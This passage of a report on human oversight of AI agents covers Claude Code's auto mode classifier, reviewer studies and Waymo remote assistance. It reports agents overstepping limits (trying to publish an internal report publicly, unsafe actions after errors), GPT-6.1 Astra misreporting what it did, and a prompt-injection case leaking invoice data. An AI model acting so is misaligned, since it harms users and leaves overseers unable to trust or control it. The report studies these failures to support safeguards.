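| Time | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows | Compare the time a careful review takes with the time the queue allows |
| Information | She sees the agent's summary but not the order or the payments | Ask a colleague to decide past claims from the same screen and see what they have to look up |
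| Competence | She can't explain her decision without repeating the agent's reason | Have her decide some claims without the agent |
| Power to refuse | She can only approve a claim or pass it on | Count how often somebody reverses her refusals without new facts |
| No penalty for refusing | Colleagues who refuse often get worse ratings or more work | Compare the ratings and workload of those who refuse often with those who rarely do |

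Article 26 mentions competence and authority, and its "necessary support" could reasonably include time and information, but it doesn't directly prohibit penalties for refusing. Mitchell and colleagues address this gap by asking companies to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward careful review.

The approval process can also penalize rejection. Suppose the supervisor can approve the agent's proposal with one click but has to write an explanation to reject it. If each explanation takes two minutes, rejecting 30 proposals takes an hour of her shift, and on a busy afternoon she will probably start approving doubtful ones. The shop could remove this difference in effort by asking for one sentence of explanation in either case.

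## The case for automatic checks and safe stops before people

An employee who has to clear 300 refunds in a shift has 96 seconds for each. If software settled 270 of them, she would have 16 minutes for each of the other 30. Supporters of automatic checks see human attention as the scarcest part of the system. They want software to settle routine cases, block clear dangers and stop safely when it can't continue, so that people answer only a few questions. This plan depends on the software correctly choosing which cases to send to a person.

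Programmers who use coding agents also face a flood of requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gap suggests that people push back more on a whole piece of work than on one command in a long series, though the 97% doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Many users had stopped answering prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so for those users an automatic check adds a safeguard where there was none.

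### How auto mode decides on an action

Anthropic built auto mode to take over most of these approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and Anthropic's later documentation describe how it works.

1. Claude Code applies the permission rules that the user or their company has written. A deny rule blocks the action, and an ask rule always brings up an approval prompt.
2. It allows actions that change nothing, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Narrow permissions, such as one to run the project's tests, still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones that would let any code run.
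3. A second model, the classifier, examines almost everything else, including most commands to the operating system and requests to outside services. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it looks again and reasons through the case.
4. Some refusals are hard. By default, the classifier should never let the agent send private code or passwords to an outsider, even if the user asks. Other refusals, such as those for releasing software to customers, give way to a listed exception or to a specific request from the user.
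5. After a refusal, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer route, not a way around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the run ends.

If the classifier returns no verdict, perhaps because its request timed out, Claude Code blocks the action. This is the right default, because a check that allowed every action when it failed would give no protection during an outage.

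A request has to be specific to override a refusal. Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, a command that can overwrite a project's shared history. A user authorises it by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo" (the folder that holds the project's code and history).

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It withholds the tool results because they could contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some context. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

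Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached. The quick look alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by mistake, and the second look cut this to 0.4%. But the full check missed 17% of the overreaching actions. With only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the check would block about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. Even if a person had to review every block, they would see only 48 of the 10,000 actions. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

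### From preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week. By late November, Anthropic's *Permission modes* listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. Organisations using the settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start with manual approval.

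Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. It also concedes that anyone who already checks every action carefully would arguably lose protection by switching to auto mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, follows the recommendation by leaving auto mode when a session touches production and verifying each step by hand, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published.

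The advice works only if the user remembers to switch modes before the agent reaches anything important. An ask rule is more dependable because the prompt appears even if the user forgot. But the rule has to cover every form of the command, since a differently worded one may not match it.

### When an agent improvises after an error

In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

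The agent had permission to put the report where colleagues could read it, not to show it to everyone, and the failed upload didn't change that. Similarly, if the shop's refund tool is down, an agent that sends the customer a $60 gift card solves her problem by spending money in a way nobody authorized. The shop should list the permitted fallbacks in advance and require separate approval for any others.

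Anthropic describes the incident in two sentences of an article promoting auto mode, and doesn't say how often such incidents happen. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested the problem independently in *Agent Meltdowns*, giving agents ordinary tasks and simulating harmless errors, such as a missing file or a web page that wouldn't load. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agent took an unsafe action of at least medium severity, and in half of those cases it didn't tell the user. Some agents that couldn't find a file searched unrelated folders or emailed third parties. Giving the models more time to think didn't make such actions less common.

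That rate is probably higher than most companies would see. Several of the agents had full access to the machine, most runs used older models, and a language model graded the results. The count also includes behaviour that did no damage, such as looking in the wrong folders. Even so, the study suggests that the failed upload was not a freak event.

### Why escalation can't depend on the agent asking

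In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It also misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The press accounts give no failure rates, so it is unclear how far short the model fell.

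The same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within scope. The persistence that helps an agent work around a broken link can also lead it to exceed a limit, so a developer who trains a model to make fewer needless stops may remove some necessary ones too. Auto mode has a similar effect because it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which leaves more for the classifier to catch.

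An agent may notice a limit and still continue without asking. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

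Escalation therefore needs triggers that the agent doesn't control, such as the refund tool's limit, an ask rule or the count of blocked actions. The agent's own questions are still useful when it doesn't know a fact or a preference. But the shop shouldn't assume there's no problem just because the agent hasn't asked anything.

### What counts as a safe stop

When a trigger fires and nobody is free to help, the agent has to stop in a safe state. Driving automation engineers call this a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over and, if necessary, bring the car to that condition, while a Level 4 car must be able to reach it alone. In the standard's example,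 a driverless car with a fault turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

The right way to stop depends on the place and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* compares a car on a motorway with a slow shuttle in a city. If the car has a minor sensor fault, it might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently. If the shuttle's forward sensor is damaged, halting at once might be better.

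J3016 also allows a car to stop in its current lane. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that if any stop the system can manage counts as minimal risk, every system that can stop meets the standard. It proposes distinguishing the stop a system can achieve from the stop expected of it. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors, and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in its lane may be the best it can do, but the system has still failed because a working one would have reached the shoulder. If the driveshaft had broken instead, stopping in the lane would have met expectations because no driver could have reached the shoulder.

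The same distinction is useful for agents. The shop might claim that its agent stops safely because it always halts when the payment service is down. It would be reasonable to also expect that no payment is in doubt, the customer knows about the delay, and the case is in a queue that a person will open. An agent that goes silent in the middle of a conversation has stopped but hasn't met this expectation.

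Stopping is easy when the agent is drafting an email, because an unsent draft commits nobody to anything and can wait until someone returns, unless there is a deadline. But a vehicle that stops at a junction may block other cars and ambulances. The danger grows when many vehicles stop together, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

A half-finished database change can also do harm if left alone. Suppose an agent is converting 10,000 customer records to a new format and stops after 6,000. The shop's website may now misread either the converted records or the other 4,000. The usual remedy is a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards as a whole. If the agent crashes halfway, the database undoes the partial work. J3016 describes a similar safeguard for cars, a function that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop when the automated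 driver is completely disabled. Both are good designs because neither depends on the part that failed.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use a similar idea for coding agents. Their tool, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and then runs the proposed command there. A second model reads a short report of the effects, and if the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. Restoring it undoes only changes inside the workspace, so Caper cuts off the network while the command runs. Because a snapshot can't recall an email or a refund, the operator of a change that includes such steps should put them last and work out beforehand how to reverse everything else.

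A safety check can cause an unsafe stop. If it judges one action at a time, it might let an agent take the shop's website offline for the database change and then block the command that brings the site back. After three blocks the agent would need to ask a person, and if it couldn't ask anyone, the run would end with the site still down. It would be safer for someone to approve the whole change, including how to bring the site back, before the agent starts. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people think more carefully about them.

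### Blind spots, vendor tests and leftover cases

A checker may share the agent's blind spots. Auto mode's classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and if that model is unavailable, Claude Code may use the agent's own model instead. Models from one developer are especially likely to repeat each other's mistakes. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier should help, but in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The agent had probably misread the user in the same way. A classifier from another developer might make this mistake less often, and a hard limit avoids it because it applies whether or not the user consented.

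Even an unrelated model will miss some dangers if it reads only the command. Wu and colleagues give the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. They built 102 tasks in which the harm lay in a program the command ran. Six existing systems allowed the harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of these tasks, compared with 7.8% for Caper. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the program was harmless.

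These tasks favour Caper because Wu and colleagues designed them around the weakness it addresses. The gap was smaller on another team's benchmark, at 6.7% against 14.8% to 21.2%. Auto mode was one of the six systems, but its classifier ran on an OpenAI model, so the results don't measure the product Anthropic ships.

Most of the other evidence for auto mode comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In Anthropic's largest experiment, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose the mode themselves, and Anthropic had told them to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure work by hand. Riskier work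 in the manual group could explain some or all of the difference.

Anthropic also paid for outside tests. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions planted in the material they read, and no attempt succeeded against the three Claude models running auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, which makes it less likely that the company had only fixed the examples it was given.

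Dekker and Woods's objection to dividing up work also applies here, because people receive whatever the software couldn't settle. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. When auto mode returns to manual approval, the agent has just hit several limits in a row, and the user may be looking at the session for the first time in hours. They have to work out what the agent has done before they can answer. Many of the blocks will also be false alarms (40 of the 48 in the example above), and a person who sees mostly false alarms may start approving everything again.

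Companies can reduce this problem by deciding in advance that some questions will go to people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his own code but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These questions come up in ordinary work, and the person answering knows the colleague who will read the message. The shop could likewise send its supervisor every refund above $100. Most would be straightforward, so she would see ordinary claims as well as the strange ones.

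## Whether people notice an agent's mistakes

Sending a supervisor every refund above $100 protects the shop only if she notices the ones she shouldn't approve. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how often people notice an agent's mistakes. Most used programming or web search tasks for which the researchers knew the right answer.

### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest experiment is Anthropic's trial of approval prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built project. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier, the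 model that blocks risky actions, on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands, barely more than the 3% of all commands that Claude Code's ordinary users refuse. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ, but with a refusal rate this low, it is doubtful whether the testers were reading the commands at all.

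The vendor planted only one command per tester, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start, unless the vendor chose the position of the planted command at random. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did.

The trial has other limits besides Anthropic's interest in the result of a study it commissioned. The testers worked on an artificial project and would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed, while an engineer working on her own company's systems has more reason to read each prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch the commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused, so the trial shows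 only how well they caught dangerous ones. Engineers at work may well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to be far more careful than the testers to close the gap of 75 percentage points with the classifier.

### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers can be found by subtraction.

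| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the testers would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but they caught six. A shortfall this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder than average for people to catch too.

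A person and a model can miss the same dangerous commands even if they think differently, because neither can tell from a one-line command what the program it starts will do. A company that multiplies their miss rates will therefore overestimate its protection, as it would with the refund reviewer who repeats the agent's mistakes. In Anthropic's trial, the overestimate is only about ten commands because the testers caught so few, but it would be much larger with a better reviewer. If a reviewer caught 80% of dangerous commands overall but only 30% of those the classifier missed, the company would expect 23 of the classifier's 116 misses to get past her, but 81 would. To find out how much a reviewer adds, the company has to test her on the commands the classifier misses.

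In auto mode, people usually don't see those misses, because a command the classifier allows runs without a prompt. All 1,053 testers would have had to keep answering prompts for the whole session to get the six extra catches.

### Fatigue and over-trust

Approval fatigue and automation bias can both lead a person to approve a bad action. Approval fatigue comes from getting too many prompts, so sending fewer should reduce it. Automation bias develops because the agent is usually right, so it can affect even someone who reviews only three cases a day, and it may get worse as agents improve.

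Plenty of evidence shows that people try to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (instructions to the operating system) run without asking, and 62% had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files (some reports fell into both groups). People file reports when something goes wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often automatic approval does harm.

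Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or time pressure more than trust. This is a reason not to design an agent to ask for approval less often when its user keeps granting it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a small test of whether people review an agent's actions better when software removes needless prompts. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day, which included an inbox, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group approved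 or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, a model let eight legitimate actions through, and the group reviewed only the other ten, including all seven that went too far.

The group that saw every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The group with fewer prompts blocked 53.9%, so there was no sign that the filter improved attention. 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the result may not apply to an engineer who answers hundreds.

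People in a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so assignment was not fully random.

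All three groups did much better than Anthropic's testers. The groups' prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreaching, whereas each tester met one dangerous command in a whole session. Not every approval was a mistake. In the group that saw everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

### What the prompt shows

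Some approval prompts leave out a fact the reviewer needs to spot a mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

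Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
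| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the estimated effect ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement.

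Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, though they had good reason to be suspicious. That prompt also took twice as long to answer as the short one. Someone with 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes answering them instead of 27, and might start approving the better prompts without reading them too. The prompt's statement of the consequences also has to be correct. In a separate test, the software Hossain and colleagues built to work out the consequences detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

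### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, perhaps partly because a plan gives them more information. It shows what the agent intends to do, which users can then disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and finds that most prompts in actual use show a raw command on a single line, the least informative form.

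But users also reject sound plans, for example because they would rather use a different database. If 10 of every 100 plans contained a serious mistake and users rejected 39 purely on taste, they would stop about four of the ten mistakes by luck. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who refused 3% of commands would refuse 30 in 1,000, and those 30 could include the dangerous one. We therefore can't tell from either rejection rate how many errors people catch. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to plant the same errors in both plans and commands.

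A good plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. A user who approves "delete the old test data" hasn't checked which files the agent will count as old.

### Checking finished work

People often leave an agent alone and look at the result afterwards. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent operates a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

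In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could correct it along the way. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. Most often, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six affected participants noticed. Another task was to order a pizza, and one of the nine attempts failed. The participant believed a log entry that three items were in the cart, but the browser showed two.

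The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a concern for plan review too, because a plan also describes a process.

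In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added an improved checklist to the full record and compared this with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers per display, two of which were wrong. They were right in 35 of 48 cases with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 with the new one. Based on the published averages, they appear to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and to have accepted 22 of the 24 correct answers with the ordinary display and all 24 with the new one.

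The new display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. These numbers are rough because the study had only 12 people. Still, a company that chose its review screen by asking supervisors how confident they felt could pick one that doesn't help them catch more mistakes.

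*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same misplaced confidence among programmers. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

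Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the required test, but many of these checks could not have found the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, wouldn't necessarily show this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

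Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A shop that wants someone to review its agent's refunds should therefore probably look for an employee who knows refunds well, even if she has never used an agent.

Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. The cause looks more like automation bias that returned after a single success. Approval fatigue is unlikely because nobody in this experiment had answered dozens of prompts.

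Some experienced developers also rely on passing tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Because the agent's code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Relying on tests this way saves a lot of time but misses the kind of defect that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Interviews can't show how many such defects reached customers.

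Reading the agent's full record would catch some errors that checking only the result misses. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In most of those runs no agent acted on the evidence, though a person reading along might have. In the other 28%, nothing in the record contradicted the error, so a reviewer would have needed outside information to notice it.

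### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Before agents were common, many experiments tested people who made decisions with advice from an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 of them in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks. The pair tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

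Those experiments mostly concerned single predictions or classifications, not agents that take many steps. The newer studies suggest that much depends on who can overrule whom. In Anthropic's trial, the testers and the classifier together stopped 943 dangerous commands, assuming either could block one, but would have stopped only 137 if both had had to agree. If the testers had had the final say, they would have stopped 143, assuming the classifier's warnings didn't change their decisions.

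In Yan's experiment, people did get the warning. The model in her second group flagged all seven overreaching actions, along with three that the user's tasks required. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all of the overreach, but the agent would have completed only eight of the 11 required actions, or 73%. With people deciding the flagged cases, the agent completed 97% of the required actions, but 46% of the overreach went through. Which result is better depends on the action, since a needless call to an airport does much less harm than a stranger reading someone's bank records. A company could let people overrule the software only on actions that are reversible and do little harm.

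These are single experiments with at most a few dozen scripted actions, so they don't replace the meta-analysis. They do fit its main pattern, which is that people add the most when they have knowledge the machine lacks. For example, a user knows whether she wants travel insurance, but she may be no better than a classifier at reading a shell command.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, sent a question to a person when it was uncertain, as most design guides recommend. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

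1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait.
2. The robotaxi, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in another lane.
3. The robotaxi contacted remote assistance, where a person answers a driverless vehicle's questions without driving it. It asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
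4. A fourth car passed the bus. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The robotaxi was in a fairly safe position until it got the answer. The NTSB's account doesn't explain the mistake. The assistant may have seen the cars driving past and assumed the bus's signals were off, or may have had a poor view, but both are guesses.

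A wrong "yes" would have kept the robotaxi waiting for another minute or so, while a wrong "no" could have killed a child. Waymo could therefore ask for more evidence, such as the agreement of a second assistant, before its vehicles act on a "no". For refunds, the shop could likewise require a second look only at the answer that is hard to undo.

One case can't show how often remote assistants are wrong, because the NTSB doesn't report how many questions they answered correctly. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. The assistant's answer also doesn't explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update was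 adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers.

The NTSB's findings are still preliminary. The investigation opened in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the final report may not appear before early 2027.

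### A trial on real work

The experiments with known errors used artificial tasks, and the cases from real work don't include a count of the errors that people caught. A field trial could test known errors in real work by turning the canary test for the shop's supervisor into an experiment. A company would plant errors in its employees' normal work with an agent and randomly assign the employees to approve every action, approve only plans, review finished work or leave everything to a classifier. It would record who or what caught each planted error, how many harmless actions people refused and how much time they spent.

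This is feasible for a large company. It would need about 250 employees in each group, with one planted error per employee, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 15% and 25%. Planting several errors per employee over some months would require fewer people, but not proportionally fewer, because one person's results tend to be similar. It would also show whether each person's attention declines over time, which Anthropic's trial could not show.

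The hardest part of the trial is keeping the work normal. Employees have to know that the company may test them, and they may read more carefully for the first few weeks, so the trial should run well beyond that. The errors should come from the agent's past mistakes, including subtle ones. An outside group should run the trial, because the companies with the most users also sell the classifiers.

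The most useful result would be the share of the classifier's misses that people catch, which was 6 of 116 in Anthropic's trial. If engineers working on their own systems caught 60 of 116, a company would have good reason to accept the interruptions. If they also caught about six, their time would be better spent on decisions where they have information that the classifier lacks.

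## Whether enough people are available when many agents ask at once

Even a reviewer who catches every mistake can't help one agent while she is busy with another. Companies rarely publish how many people they keep ready or how often their agents need them. Robotaxis provide the best public evidence. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused many of them to send requests for help on the same evening, and officials then demanded figures.

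### How a robotaxi asks for help

When a Waymo car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it asks a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and sends back advice that the software can use or reject. Nobody watches the car between questions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The 70 include a specialist team in the United States that handles collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 were free for ordinary questions.

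This ratio means little without knowing how often the cars request help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for that frequency. All seven refused to give it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility replied that such numbers change quickly and could mislead, because companies count requests differently. Waymo called its figures trade secrets. Different counting methods do make it hard to compare companies, but a regulator checking whether 70 people are enough for Waymo would need only Waymo's figures.

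In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it plans staffing by tracking requests by city and time of day and combining this with projections of trips and mileage. Each request goes to an available assistant with the right certification, who usually deals with it in seconds and then returns to a shared pool. Waymo adds that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. This planning should work well for a busy Friday evening, but it is much less useful for an event with no precedent in the data.

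Markey's office also compared latency, the time a message takes to travel between a vehicle and an assistant. May Mobility's messages typically took 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Motional's took 300. Waymo's took about 150 to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. The worst cases were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

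The companies reply that latency matters less when the vehicle drives itself. They say it can stop safely without an answer. They also say it would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car in Austin that passed a school bus after a wrong answer is a counterexample.

Latency also has little to do with whether enough people are available. Half a second of latency is trivial if the car has to wait ten minutes for someone to become free. Markey asked for the average and worst-case time before a person responds, but Waymo gave only the average, "a matter of seconds".

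### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software sends a human assistant a request to confirm that the car can proceed, and the car waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

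In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives the timing.

1. The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
2. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power.
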